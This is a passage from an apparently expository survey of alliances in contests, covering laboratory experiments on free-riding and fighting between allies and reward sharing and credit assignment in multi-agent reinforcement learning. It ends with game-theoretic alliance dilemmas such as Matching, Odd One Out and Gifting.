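- *Share900:* the same game with a prize of 900 tokens and an effort limit of 500.
- *Fight:* victorious allies fought a second contest for the whole 450 tokens.
- *No history:* two strangers fought that same contest without ever having been allies.

When the prize is 450 tokens and the allies split it equally, the two allies together spend 50 tokens in equilibrium and the lone player spends 100. In the last six rounds, each ally spent about 16.4% of the prize, or 74 tokens, and the lone player spent 30.5%, or 137 tokens. The pair spent almost three times the predicted amount and had about an even chance of winning, instead of the predicted one in three. Doubling the prize roughly doubled everyone's effort, so the students were paying attention to the money.

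Free-riding was much weaker than the theory predicts, but the allies did not profit from this. At these average efforts, each ally could expect about 43 tokens a round, slightly less than the 50 in equilibrium. The lone player lost far more from the extra spending and could expect about 80 tokens instead of 200.

Ke and colleagues found that the prospect of an internal fight did not significantly reduce the allies' combined effort, which should have fallen from 50 tokens to 18. Allies each spent an estimated 7 tokens less in the Fight treatment than in the Share treatment, a difference well within the margin of error, and the lone player spent somewhat more.

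Once the allies had won, they fought each other about as hard as strangers did. In equilibrium, each player spends 112.5 tokens in the second contest. Strangers spent about 180 in the later rounds, and former allies spent an estimated 8 fewer, an insignificant difference. But only 24 students played the no-history treatment, and the estimate is too rough to rule out a difference of 40 tokens. In the early rounds, players whose partners had spent heavily against the common enemy spent more against those partners.

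The questionnaire afterwards showed somewhat more free-riding and more loyalty than the averages did. About a third of allies who split the prize said they had tried to spend less than their partner and benefit from the partner's effort. Among those who faced an internal fight, 48% said so, and people who said this had in fact spent less. Asked about the second contest, 37.5% of former allies said they had kept their effort low so that both players would earn more, compared with 16.7% of strangers.

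In the later rounds of the Fight treatment, an ally spent about 67 tokens for a less than even chance of reaching a second contest worth about 55 tokens after its costs. The average ally lost money, so these students were not maximising their earnings. Ke and colleagues suggest that some players enjoy winning, or just playing, and so pay to reach another contest. Others may spend heavily at first to show their partner how much they want to win.

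### When allies can choose peace

*Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013) reports an experiment with 282 people and 24 rounds in which victorious allies could choose whether to fight each other, unlike in the previous experiment. After beating the lone player, each ally voted either to split the 450 tokens equally or to fight for them. If the votes differed, a fight followed nine times out of ten. Players who care only about money should always vote to split, since an equal split gives each ally 225 tokens and an equilibrium fight only 112.5 on average.

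In two treatments, before the contest with the lone player, the allies had to make a non-binding declaration of what they intended to do. The declaration stayed secret in one treatment, and everyone saw it in the other. In a further treatment, a peaceful settlement gave one ally 70% and the other 30%. The allies knew this split from the start, but who would get the larger share was decided at random only after they had won.

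| Treatment | Votes to fight | Victories followed by a fight |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 13.6% | 24.0% |
| Equal split, secret declarations | 16.8% | 27.5% |
| Equal split, public declarations | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| 70–30 split | 32.6% | 54.5% |

Declarations made no significant difference to how often allies fought or how much they spent against the lone player. Of the public declarations, 89% were peaceful, compared with 81% of the secret ones. Players who went back on a public declaration had usually promised to split and then voted to fight, while those who went back on a secret one more often switched to peace. But players took public threats seriously. An ally whose partner had publicly announced a fight spent about 31 fewer tokens against the lone player.

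The unequal split more than doubled the frequency of fights. A player with the 30% share could have had 135 tokens for certain. Former allies who fought spent an average of 165 tokens each, which left them with about 60. Many of the disadvantaged players fought anyway, which suggests that they cared about their partner's share as well as their own.

In this treatment, the prospect of a fight did weaken the alliance. Allies spent about 17 tokens less against the lone player than the average of around 54 under the equal split. The same paper says the published *Brothers in Arms* article found that compulsory internal fights discourage effort, but the working-paper version, which supplies the figures above, reports no significant drop. The effect probably exists, but it is smaller than the theory predicts.

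Free-riding also made peace less likely. The more a player had spent against the common enemy compared with her partner, the more likely she was to vote for a fight. Both allies fought harder when their contributions had been very unequal.

### Chosen and imposed alliances

Outside the laboratory, players often choose their allies. *Endogenous group formation in experimental contests* (Herbst, Konrad and Morath, 2013) compared alliances that players chose with alliances that the computer imposed. The 231 participants played 15 rounds of each kind, again for a prize of 450 tokens, which allies always split equally. In the rounds with a choice, two of the three players voted on whether to form an alliance, and chance decided if they disagreed.

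Players who care only about money have no reason to prefer allying or standing alone, because each expects V/9 either way. So Herbst and colleagues attached a fee of 5 tokens to one of the two options. Once players had some experience, 63% voted to ally when the fee was on standing alone, and 49% voted to ally when it was on the alliance.

Players who had spent more than average when they fought alone were less likely to want an ally. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015), the published version of the study, concludes that weakly motivated players have an incentive to join an alliance and free-ride on a partner's effort, so strongly motivated players prefer to fight alone.

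If the keenest players avoid alliances, chosen alliances should be weak. In fact, their members spent 62.9 tokens each, compared with 51.9 in imposed alliances. The votes explain part of the difference:

| How the alliance arose | Ally's average effort |
|---|---|
| The computer imposed it | 51.9 |
| Both voted for it | 59.4 |
| The ally voted for it, the partner against | 49.6 |
| The ally voted against it, the partner for | 87.4 |

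The largest contributions came from players who had not wanted an ally. They seem to have guessed, correctly, that a partner who was eager to join would not spend much, and they spent more to compensate. When Herbst and colleagues counted only the chosen alliances that both members wanted, the estimated gain in effort fell from 9.6 tokens to 4.6. The smaller gain is still statistically significant and may reflect loyalty between people who chose each other.

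Despite their extra effort, chosen alliances won only slightly more often than imposed ones (48.2% of contests compared with 47.3%), and their average payoff was lower (40.4 tokens compared with 46.8). Lone players knew how each alliance had formed, and by the main estimate they spent about 13 tokens more against chosen ones, though a simpler statistical test did not confirm this increase.

### Contests between groups

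In these experiments, the alliance faces a single outsider. *Behavior in Group Contests* (Sheremeta, 2015) reviews the many other experiments in which one group competes against another. The earliest were the team games of the psychologists Amnon Rapoport and Gary Bornstein, in which each member of two competing groups decided whether to contribute.

Erev, Bornstein and Galili studied free-riding in an orange grove in 1993. They paid some pickers for their own oranges and others an equal share of what their group picked. A third set worked in groups that competed for a bonus. People picked 35% more when their group was in competition. Their output also tended to rise over time, while it tended to fall under the other two schemes. Competition between groups thus prevented much of the free-riding.

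In later experiments, people paid with money and showed the same enthusiasm. In some contests between groups of four, members spent up to five times the equilibrium amount, with very little free-riding. People also overspend when they compete alone, but by less, with a median excess of 72% across 30 experiments.

Researchers still disagree about why groups overspend. People may enjoy winning, make mistakes or want to finish ahead of others. None of this depends on having allies, so Sheremeta doubts that it explains why groups overspend more than individuals do. Even in experiments without any rival, people contribute more than selfish players would, and in a contest they may direct this generosity towards their own side. Another possible explanation is that loyalty to one's own group goes together with hostility to the other, though the evidence for loyalty is much better than that for hostility.

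Groups can reduce free-riding further by talking among themselves, following a leader or punishing members who contribute little. In an experiment by Abbink and colleagues, effort rose to as much as nine times the equilibrium level when group members could punish one another. When both groups reduce free-riding, neither gains an advantage, and all the extra effort is wasted. In a study by Cason and colleagues, groups kept choosing to talk among themselves even though it lowered their earnings. Talk between rival groups can instead lead them to compete less hard.

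### How allies share the prize and combine their efforts

An obvious way to discourage free-riding is to divide the prize in proportion to effort. As the first section showed, Ada's expected share under this rule is the same as if she were competing alone. Each of the three players therefore spends 2V/9, and the allies win two times in three instead of one time in three.

But each ally still expects V/9, as under the equal split, because the extra effort of competing with her partner for a larger share cancels the gain from winning more often. Cleo's expected payoff falls from 4V/9 to V/9. Allies who mainly want to beat the outsider should therefore prefer proportional shares, but those who care only about their net payoff have no reason to.

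Experiments confirm the effect on effort. Sheremeta reports three studies that compared the rules directly, and in all three people contributed more under proportional sharing than under an equal split. In another experiment, members worked harder when they had to bargain over the prize than when they split it equally.

Boudreau and Sanders, in *Tullock contest alliances with proportional prize-sharing agreements*, look for the same pattern in NATO's history. In its early years, the alliance relied on nuclear deterrence, which protected every member no matter how much it spent. Richer members then spent a larger share of their national income on defence than poorer ones did. From 1967, NATO planned to meet smaller attacks with conventional forces, so a country's own spending did more for its own safety. The correlation between wealth and defence burden disappeared, then returned in the 2000s,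 when members' benefits again matched their burdens less closely. This history fits the theory, but threats, weapons and membership changed over the same period, so we can't tell from it whether the sharing of benefits was the cause.

Free-riding also depends on how allies' efforts combine. In the contests so far, only the sum counts, so one ally's effort can replace another's. An earlier experiment by Sheremeta compared this arrangement with two others. When a group was only as strong as its weakest member, free-riding almost vanished, because nobody could rely on a partner to make up for a low contribution. When only the best effort counted, the players who valued the prize most contributed nearly all the effort. Groups spent the most when efforts were summed. All the groups shared the prize equally, so the results might differ under proportional shares.

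### Larger groups

The economist Mancur Olson argued that a small group can beat a large one because its members have less reason to free-ride. Suppose a group of three competes with a group of five in a Tullock contest, and the winners split the prize equally. A win is worth V/3 to each member of the small group and V/5 to each member of the large one. By the formula above, the small group wins with probability (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/5) = 5/8. For the same reason, Cleo, who plays alone, has an advantage over Ada and Ben under the equal split.

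The predicted effect of group size depends on how the winners share the prize. If every winner gets a full prize, each side wins half the time whatever its size. If the winners divide the prize in proportion to effort, all players exert the same effort, so a group of five facing a group of three wins with probability 5/8.

Kugler, Rapoport and Pazy tested both the equal and the proportional rule with groups of three and five, as Sheremeta describes. Under the equal rule, theory predicted an effort of 7.8 from each member of the small group and 2.8 from each member of the large group. Under the proportional rule, it predicted 32.8 from everyone. The larger group was more likely to win under both rules.

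All the other experiments in the review that varied group size had similar results. In Rapoport and Bornstein's game, members of the group of five contributed less than members of the group of three, as Olson would expect, but the larger group still won more often. This may be because people generally overspend. If each person spends something extra out of enthusiasm or loyalty, a larger group receives more of this extra spending, so free-riding reduces its advantage without reversing it.

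### Proposed answers to the alliance formation puzzle

Theorists have looked for conditions under which even selfish players would benefit from an alliance. Konrad's *Strategic aspects of fighting in alliances* surveys several, including limited budgets, efforts that reinforce each other, information shared between allies, and loyalty to the group.

*The alliance formation puzzle and capacity constraints* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2009) shows that budget limits of intermediate size can make an alliance worthwhile despite free-riding and the prospect of a fight between the allies. For example, if the side that spends more is certain to win and each player's spending is capped, two allies can together spend more than a third player can match.

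However, a spending limit does not make every alliance profitable. Suppose no player in the Tullock contest can spend more than V/9. Three players competing separately each spend the limit and expect 2V/9, or about 0.22V. If Ada and Ben ally and split the prize, they win 53% of the time, but they still free-ride and each expects only 0.20V. The Munich experiments provide little evidence about the spending-limit explanation because their limit of 250 tokens was much higher than the efforts most players chose against the common enemy.

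*Rising costs of effort.* Each unit of effort may cost a player more than the last, as when a tired worker stays on for another hour. Two allies can then produce the same total effort as one opponent at a lower total cost, because each exerts less. Suppose x units of effort cost x²/V. Under the equal split, Ada and Ben together now match Cleo's effort and win half the time, rather than a third.

Even so, each ally expects slightly less than she would alone, 0.219V instead of 0.222V. If the allies agree on their effort, the figure rises to 0.232V. In this example, rising costs make the alliance worthwhile only if the allies can overcome free-riding. There is little direct evidence, because most of the experiments here charge a constant price for each unit of effort. Sheremeta lists rising costs among the conditions that still need testing.

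*Lower effort costs within the alliance.* Allies may also lower each other's costs. For example, two neighbours who ally no longer have to patrol their shared border. In Boudreau and Sanders's model, any such saving makes an alliance with an equal split worthwhile. If each unit of effort costs allies 29% less, they win 41% of the time and each expects about 0.15V, compared with 0.11V alone. Proportional shares raise their chance of winning to 83% and each ally's expected payoff to about 0.17V. In this case, the rule that curbs free-riding also benefits the allies, because more of the effort comes from the players with lower costs. The evidence for such savings comes mostly from examples, such as air and ground forces that support each other, rather than from controlled tests.

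Group loyalty may lead allies to spend more than their own share of the prize would justify. This explanation has the most experimental support. Allies in Munich spent far more than selfish players would, and slightly more still when both allies had chosen the alliance. But players also overspend when they have no allies, so loyalty can't explain all the excess. Loyalty also seems to fade quickly once the common enemy is gone, judging by the fights between former allies.

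People tend to overspend in contests, which gives them another reason to ally that selfish and fully rational players would not have. When the computer in Herbst and colleagues' experiment made everyone compete alone, the players who could otherwise have allied spent 136 tokens each on average, instead of the 100 in equilibrium. Since each had one chance in three of winning 450 tokens, their average profit was about 14. Members of imposed alliances earned 46.8 on average. In theory, players should have earned the same in both situations, but the alliance saved its members from a much more wasteful contest.

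## How reward is shared among teammates in training

The programmer who writes the training reward for artificial teammates sets each one's goal. The programmer can reward each agent for what it does itself, for the team's result, or for a mixture of the two.

Purely individual and purely shared rewards both have drawbacks. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a fighting game between two teams of five, in which a Priest can heal teammates but can't hurt opponents. If agents earned reward only for their own kills, the Priest would never earn anything. If all five shared a single reward for winning, the Priest would get the same reward for a win whether it healed all game or stood idle. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which agent's actions led to a reward.

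### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

The best-known mixture of individual and shared rewards comes from OpenAI Five, a system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each agent acts roughly 20,000 times. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the agents earned points throughout the game as well as for winning. For example, a hero gained 0.006 points for each unit of gold and lost 1 for dying, while every hero on the team gained 5 for a win.

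A parameter called team spirit, written τ, set how far the heroes shared these points. If ρ_i is hero i's own points, ρ̄ is its team's average and ρ̄_opp is the opposing team's average, then the hero's reward is

r_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τρ̄ − ρ̄_opp.

Each hero keeps its own reward when τ = 0, and all five get the same reward when τ = 1. Changing τ changes how the reward is divided, but not the team's total. A death subtracts 1 from the dead hero's reward when τ = 0, and 0.2 from each of the five heroes' rewards when τ = 1.

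Subtracting the opponents' average makes the two teams' rewards add up to zero, so a team earns reward only by doing better than its opponents. Without the subtraction, both teams could earn more by leaving each other alone and gathering gold, which would give them a common interest that they don't have in the game itself.

Suppose an agent can do something that costs it 1 point and gives a teammate 3. The team's total rises by 2, so the average over five teammates rises by 2/5. The agent's reward changes by

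(1 − τ) × (−1) + τ × 2/5 = −1 + 7τ/5.

The act increases the agent's reward only if τ is greater than 5/7, or about 0.71. In a team of two, τ would only need to exceed 1/2, because each member's share of the average is larger. The threshold also falls if the act hurts the opponents. If they lose 5 points in total, their average drops by 1, which offsets the agent's loss, so the act increases the agent's reward at any τ above zero.

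OpenAI raised team spirit from 0.3 to 1.0 over the ten months of the main training run. In a two-month rerun with the final version of the game and code, OpenAI raised it from 0.3 to 0.8, starting on day 13. Both runs began below the threshold in the example and ended above it.

Berner and colleagues ultimately wanted agents to act for the success of the whole team, which corresponds to a team spirit of τ = 1. They started with a low value so that each agent would get a less noisy reward for learning to fight well individually.

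### Why agents learn slowly from a shared reward

A simple model that leaves out the opponents shows how much sharing rewards can add to the noise. Suppose an agent tries a new move that slightly raises its own points and affects nobody else. All five teammates' points also vary by luck from game to game, independently and to the same extent.

If an agent keeps its own points, only its own luck obscures the effect of a better move. If its team of five shares all points equally, the effect on the agent's reward is only a fifth as large, and the reward now includes the luck of all five players. Some of that luck averages out, but the noise falls only by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, so the agent needs five times as many games to detect the improvement with the same confidence.

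When τ is between 0 and 1, the agent's reward gives weight w = 1 − τ + τ/5 to its own points and τ/5 to each teammate's. The agent then needs 1 + 4(τ/5)²/w² times as many games as at τ = 0.

| Team spirit τ | Agent's gain from paying 1 to give a teammate 3 | Games needed to detect a better move, relative to τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | −0.58 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | −0.30 | 1.11 |
| 0.8 | +0.12 | 1.79 |
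| 1 | +0.40 | 5.00 |

In this model, a little reward sharing adds almost nothing to the number of games needed for training, but raising the level of sharing from 0.8 to 1 nearly triples that number. At 0.8, the agent already has a reason to help its teammate.

Berner and colleagues tested different values of τ in small training runs. Agents with τ = 0 improved fastest at first, until they were slightly better than a simple hand-written program. Agents with τ = 0.3 and τ = 0.5 soon overtook them. Berner and colleagues expected τ = 1 to work best later in training, but these runs covered only the early stages.

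The rerun's schedule included a step to τ = 1, but OpenAI stopped training before that step because the new agents had already passed the old ones. The new agents beat the old ones in over 98% of games, so full sharing wasn't necessary to play at that level. The rerun also had the advantage of training on the final version of the game from the start, so its result doesn't show that τ = 0.8 is better than τ = 1.

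Individual rewards make credit assignment easier, but some difficulties of learning alongside others remain. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) points out that teammates still affect what happens in the game even if they have no effect on an agent's reward. An action that worked earlier in training may later fail because a teammate has learned to act differently.

### Idle teammates

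A shared reward can also lead one agent to stop contributing. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, trained a single program to control two agents and found that it often used only one. They call this the lazy agent problem. Once one agent has learned something useful, the second agent's exploration interferes with the first and lowers the team's reward, so the program learns to keep the second agent out of the way.

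Their example is a two-player football team rewarded for the number of goals it scores. If one player becomes the better scorer, the team does worse on average when the weaker player shoots. The weaker player therefore learns not to shoot and never gets the practice it needs to improve.

The idle agent differs from people who free-ride by leaving the effort to their allies, because it saves no effort and gains nothing at its teammate's expense. Both agents would earn more if it learned to play well, but its first attempts lower their shared reward.

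Agents that train separately on a shared reward run into a related problem. When a teammate scores out of sight, an agent that was standing still also gets the reward and may learn to stand still more often. Sunehag and colleagues call these spurious rewards.

### Estimating each agent's contribution

One remedy is to keep the team's result as the goal but pay each agent for the difference it made. Kagan Tumer and David Wolpert developed this idea, called the difference reward. If G is the team's reward and a is the list of everyone's actions, agent i receives

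D_i = G(a) − G(a_−i, c_i),

where the second term is what the team would have earned if agent i had taken some default action c_i, such as doing nothing, and everyone else had acted the same. If a team earns 10 points and would have earned 8 with Ada standing still, Ada receives 2. An agent that really does stand still receives 0, however well the team does.

The second term doesn't depend on what the agent actually does, so the agent can raise D_i only by raising the team's reward. In the earlier example, it would receive 2 for giving up 1 so that a teammate gains 3, and would therefore help. The drawback is that calculating D_i requires working out what would have happened otherwise. Sunehag and colleagues note that this can be impractical because it requires knowledge of the state of the whole system.

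Their own method, value decomposition, learns to divide the credit from experience. It assumes that the team's expected future reward is approximately a sum with one term for each of its d agents:

Q(h¹, …, h^d, a¹, …, a^d) ≈ Q₁(h¹, a¹) + … + Q_d(h^d, a^d).

Here h^i is what agent i has seen and done so far, and a^i is the action it is considering. A neural network estimates each term. During training, the program adds the estimates, compares the total with the reward the team gets, and adjusts all the networks to reduce the error. The program doesn't need data on how much each agent contributed. After training, each agent picks the action with the highest value in its own term. This also maximises the sum, so the agents can act without consulting one another.

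Sunehag and colleagues tested value decomposition on two-player maze games with no opponents, in which each agent saw only the few squares around it. The method did much better than separate learners or a single controller, especially when the agents also shared network weights, had assigned roles or could pass information to each other.

A sum of individual values can't represent how the value of one player's action depends on what a teammate does. Suppose Ada and Ben score 1 if they both choose heads or both choose tails, and 0 otherwise. If each tries heads and tails equally often, the best-fitting sum gives every combination a value of 1/2, so it doesn't reflect their need to match. Later methods combine the individual values more flexibly, but this hasn't always helped. Hawili and colleagues cite a re-analysis of six maps from a StarCraft benchmark in which the reported advantage of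 one such method, QMIX, over value decomposition disappeared.

### Credit in teams of language models

Difference rewards are easier to calculate when the agents are language models working through a shared written record. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) rely on the fact that this record can contain everything a later agent reads. Their method, C3, replaces one message with an alternative and lets the team finish from there. The difference in the final reward shows how much the original message was worth, apart from random variation between runs.

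When training a team of two agents, C3 did better than MAGRPO, the stronger existing method in the comparison. It also used 37% fewer training tokens than another method, MAPPO, because it only had to regenerate the messages that came after the change. In a game with opponents, C3 would also have to rerun their replies, which is feasible with programs but not with people.

*COSAC* (2026) also estimates each agent's contribution, in a team of four small Qwen3 models that answered science questions in turn, each seeing the reasoning and answers of those before it. When the reward required the team to agree on the correct answer, the final team reward was 0.910 with individual credit and 0.838 with MA-GRPO, the comparison method, but the margins of error (about 0.04 each) overlap. The advantage was clearer in the average score over all of training, which was 0.721 with individual credit and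 0.663 with MA-GRPO. The test used only ten questions.

Other methods, which the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes, vary in how they estimate contributions:

- SHARP samples different subsets of the team and measures what each agent adds to them.
- M-GRPO, for a main agent with several sub-agents, compares the results of differently composed teams and then assigns credit within each agent's own run.
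- LLM-MCA has a language model read the whole interaction and judge what each agent contributed.
- QLLM has a language model write a short program that calculates the credit.

In a team of language models, unlike the fixed teams in older games, an agent called an orchestrator may decide whether to create other agents and what to ask of them. A bad result may therefore be the orchestrator's fault rather than theirs. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) finds that few methods assign credit to orchestrators or to individual messages.

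The C3 and COSAC experiments use a common task with no rival team. The language models trained on Werewolves, described in the first section, do face opponents, but every teammate gets the same reward. *ROAR* (2026), which tests multimodal models in a shooting game, also scores whole teams in its level with opposing sides. Three-quarters of the score is the share of opponents defeated, and a quarter is the share of the game the team survived. A team could get 0.25 by hiding throughout, and the score doesn't show which members fought.

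Hawili and colleagues put a team controlled by the language model Qwen3.5-9B against their strongest trained agents. Its members made legal moves but did not play as a team.

### Learned rewards in capture the flag

In DeepMind's capture-the-flag project, the training process itself determined what to reward. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents in teams of two on a version of the video game Quake III Arena. Each team tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base, and the team with more captures wins. A game lasts five minutes, during which each agent takes 4,500 actions.

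Jaderberg and colleagues found that capture-the-flag agents rewarded only for the final result learned nothing. (In Dota 2, agents rewarded only for winning did eventually beat a hand-written program consistently, but they learned much more slowly than with the detailed points.) Jaderberg and colleagues also tried the game's standard points, which share most of the credit for a capture but none for a pickup. A player gets 6 points for capturing the flag and 5 when a teammate captures it, but 1 for picking up the flag and nothing when a teammate does. Agents trained on these points improved, but levelled off below the strongest human players.

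For the final system, the researchers trained a population of 30 agents, each with its own weights for 13 events in the game. Training worked on two levels:

1. Each agent learned by reinforcement to maximise its own weighted points.
2. The program regularly compared the agents' chances of winning. Agents that did poorly copied the network and the weights of better ones, sometimes with small random changes.

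The comparison counted only team wins, so the reward weights could change in whatever way helped the team win. Early in training, the agents gave a large weight to picking up the opponents' flag. Later that weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opponent capturing the flag both doubled.

The researchers measured cooperation by having pairs of identical agents fetch flags in unfamiliar mazes without opponents. Agents with the learned weights collected 23 flags per match, while agents that used the standard points but were otherwise the same collected 14. The complete system, which also processed events on two timescales, collected 37.

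DeepMind's *Capture the Flag* reports a tournament with 40 people in which pairs of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than pairs of humans. Participants also rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players. The agents had trained with many different partners, so they could not rely on the habits of a particular teammate.

### Whether full sharing works best

Even when the goal is for the team to succeed, team success may not be the best reward for agents to learn from. In experiments that vary how much reward teammates share, full sharing is sometimes among the best arrangements, but mixing individual and team reward, or sharing within a smaller group, often works better.

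*The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2022) defines each agent's reward as a weighted sum of three parts: its own reward, the average reward of its team and the average reward of all agents. The weights add up to 1. If the weight on the average of all agents is zero, the weight on the team average is the same as OpenAI's team spirit.

The main test was Cleanup, a game in which agents get a reward of 1 for each apple they pick. Apples grow only if somebody cleans the river, which earns no reward. Six agents played in three pairs, and the game between the pairs was not zero-sum. The table shows the mean reward for four of the 21 mixtures.

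| Weight on own reward | Weight on pair's average | Weight on average of all six | Mean reward per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 230.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 249.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 299.4 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 305.5 |

Agents trained only on their own reward did worst. But agents that shared all reward among the six also did poorly, because typically four cleaned and only two picked apples. The cleaners got so much reward from the two pickers that they had little incentive to learn to pick apples themselves. When each agent's own reward had a weight of 0.2, two agents cleaned, four picked, and the mean reward was 33% higher.

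Full sharing within each pair was also among the five best mixtures, so the poor result came from sharing among six agents, not from full sharing itself. The best of 21 mixtures will look somewhat better than it really is, because which one scores highest depends partly on luck. But several neighbouring mixtures also did well.

In a simpler test, 25 agents in five teams repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma with random partners. Agents that shared all their reward with the whole population learned to cooperate with everyone, the best possible result in that game. Agents that shared reward only within their own team often learned to cooperate with other teams too, even though they had an incentive to defect.

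In *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) explain why a small team can learn better than a lone agent or a large team. Suppose one agent has to press a switch before anyone can collect a reward somewhere else. A lone agent gets nothing when it presses the switch, so it may not learn that pressing is useful. An agent with teammates gets a share of any reward they collect at that moment.

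As the team grows, however, each agent's actions affect the average reward less. Radke and colleagues prove that the information this reward carries about the team's actions falls to zero as the team becomes very large. In one small game, a lone agent earned 25.2% of the highest possible reward and a team of two earned 66.5%, but adding more agents brought diminishing returns. In Cleanup, teams of two and four did best. In teams of six, three agents cleaned the river, but two of them mostly covered the same stretch.

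Larger teams in these tests also meant more agents on the map, so crowding may explain part of the decline. The earlier experiment with three-part rewards avoids this problem because it always had six agents. In a follow-up paper, *Learning to Learn Group Alignment* (Radke and Tilbury, 2023), agents adjust the three reward weights as they learn.

Less evidence exists about how much sharing is best in games with opponents, where full sharing remains common even in very large teams. *Learning Large-Scale Competitive Team Behaviors with Mean-Field Interactions* (2025) simulates battles in which Blue agents try to reach a target alive. When the fraction of the Blue team that has done so increases, every Blue agent receives 100 times the increase as its reward, and Red receives the negative of that amount. In a team of 1,000, one agent's arrival would change everyone's reward by only 0.1.

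In MARL-BattleGrounds, a team gets 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The strongest learning method trained each agent independently, using a network with memory. After 40 million steps, its teams lost to all three hand-written opponents, but after 250 million they won 579 of 600 games against them. The agents still played poorly with unfamiliar teammates. The methods in the benchmark differ in more than how they share reward, so we can't tell from the results which degree of sharing is best.

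The best degree of sharing may also depend on the learning algorithm. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) compared algorithms in games where agents have partly conflicting interests. When each agent received only its own reward, algorithms that pool the agents' information during training did best. When rewards partly depended on other agents' results, independent learners did best in some of the games, and the ranking changed again under a fully cooperative reward.

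## Why learning agents fail to form alliances and what contracts change

When a game's rules don't assign teams, agents have to find an ally, and each agent may then gain by letting its ally down.

Hughes and colleagues devised a test for this alliance dilemma. In a three-player game, they fix one player's strategy and write the other two players' payoffs as a two-player table. If at least one fixed strategy makes that table a social dilemma, the full game contains an alliance dilemma.

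Two small games show the two motives behind a social dilemma, greed and fear, one at a time.

### Matching and Odd One Out

Ada, Ben and Cleo play for a pot worth 1, each choosing heads or tails at the same time. If all three choose the same side, each gets 1/3. Otherwise, one player differs from the other two. In Matching, the odd player gets nothing and the others get 1/2 each. In Odd One Out, the odd player takes the whole pot.

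Suppose Cleo is what Hughes and colleagues call a stubborn player and always chooses heads. The table shows the payoffs of Ada, Ben and Cleo, in that order.

| Ada | Ben | Matching | Odd One Out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails | Tails | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Tails | Heads | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Heads | Tails | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Heads | Heads | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

*Matching* is a dilemma of fear. If Cleo chooses heads, Ada and Ben do best by both choosing tails, which leaves Cleo as the odd player. Ada can't profit by betraying Ben, since she gets 1/2 whether she chooses tails with him or heads with Cleo. But if Ben chooses heads, Ada gets nothing for tails and 1/3 for heads.

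Let Ada choose tails with probability x and Ben with probability y. Her expected payoff is

y/2 + (1 − x)(1 − y)/3.

As x rises, this changes at the rate −(1 − y)/3, which is negative unless Ben is certain to choose tails. An agent that learns to increase its reward therefore chooses heads more often. So does its partner, and the more often one chooses heads, the stronger the other's incentive to do the same. Hughes and colleagues found that the two agents ended up choosing heads from every starting point except full cooperation. Each then gets 1/3 instead of 1/2, and Cleo gets 1/3 instead of nothing.

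*Odd One Out* is a dilemma of greed. The cooperative choice is now heads, the same side as Cleo, because it stops her from winning alone. If Ben chooses heads, Ada gets 1/3 by joining him and 1 by choosing tails. If he chooses tails, she gets nothing either way, so she has no reason to fear being exploited.

If x and y now stand for the probabilities of heads, Ada's expected payoff is xy/3 + (1 − x)y = y(1 − 2x/3). This falls as x rises, so both agents learn to choose tails more and more often. Their rewards drift towards 0, and Cleo wins the pot.

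The best they could do with separate choices is easy to work out. If each chooses heads with the same probability p, they get 2/3 between them when both do so and 1 when exactly one does. Their expected total is

2p²/3 + 2p(1 − p) = 2p − 4p²/3,

which is largest at p = 3/4. The total is then 3/4, or 3/8 each.

Ada and Ben could do better by taking turns winning. If Ada chooses heads and Ben tails, Cleo has to match one of them, and the other wins the whole pot. By alternating, the allies can average 1/2 each. A shared coin flip would serve the same purpose. But if Cleo always chooses the same side, the ally whose turn it is to lose gets nothing from either choice, and so has no immediate reason to keep to the arrangement.

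The agents can also fail without a stubborn opponent. Hughes and colleagues show that when all three learn Odd One Out together, an even mix of heads and tails is an unstable equilibrium. One player drifts to heads, another to tails, and the third to either side. The player whose choice differs from the others' then wins every game, and the other two get nothing.

### How common alliance dilemmas are

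Hughes and colleagues sampled 1,000 symmetric games of this kind, varying the odd player's share of the pot. That share is p for choosing tails against two heads and q for choosing heads against two tails, and the other two players split the rest. Matching has p = q = 0, and Odd One Out has p = q = 1. For each game, they tried 11 stubborn strategies, from never choosing heads to always choosing it. In 54% of the games, at least one of these strategies created a social dilemma.

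If p and q are equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, exactly 5/9 of games (about 56%) contain a dilemma. In 4/9 of games, the odd player gets more than 1/3 on both sides, and the dilemma always involves greed. In 1/9 of games, the odd player gets less than 1/3 on both sides, and the dilemma always involves fear. In the remaining games, the choice that is best for each ally is also best for the pair. Dilemmas were more common when the stubborn player was more predictable.

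### Gifting

The same problem arises in Gifting, a longer game in which players move in turn. Each of the three players starts with five chips of her own colour. On her turn, she must either give one of these to another player or discard it. After 15 turns, whoever holds the most chips wins a pot worth 1, and tied players split it equally.

If everyone discards everything, all three finish with no chips and get 1/3 each. Ada can't improve on this alone, because a gift to Ben would leave him with the only chip and the whole pot. Discarding is therefore an equilibrium. But if Ada and Ben give each other one chip and discard the rest, they tie ahead of Cleo and get 1/2 each.

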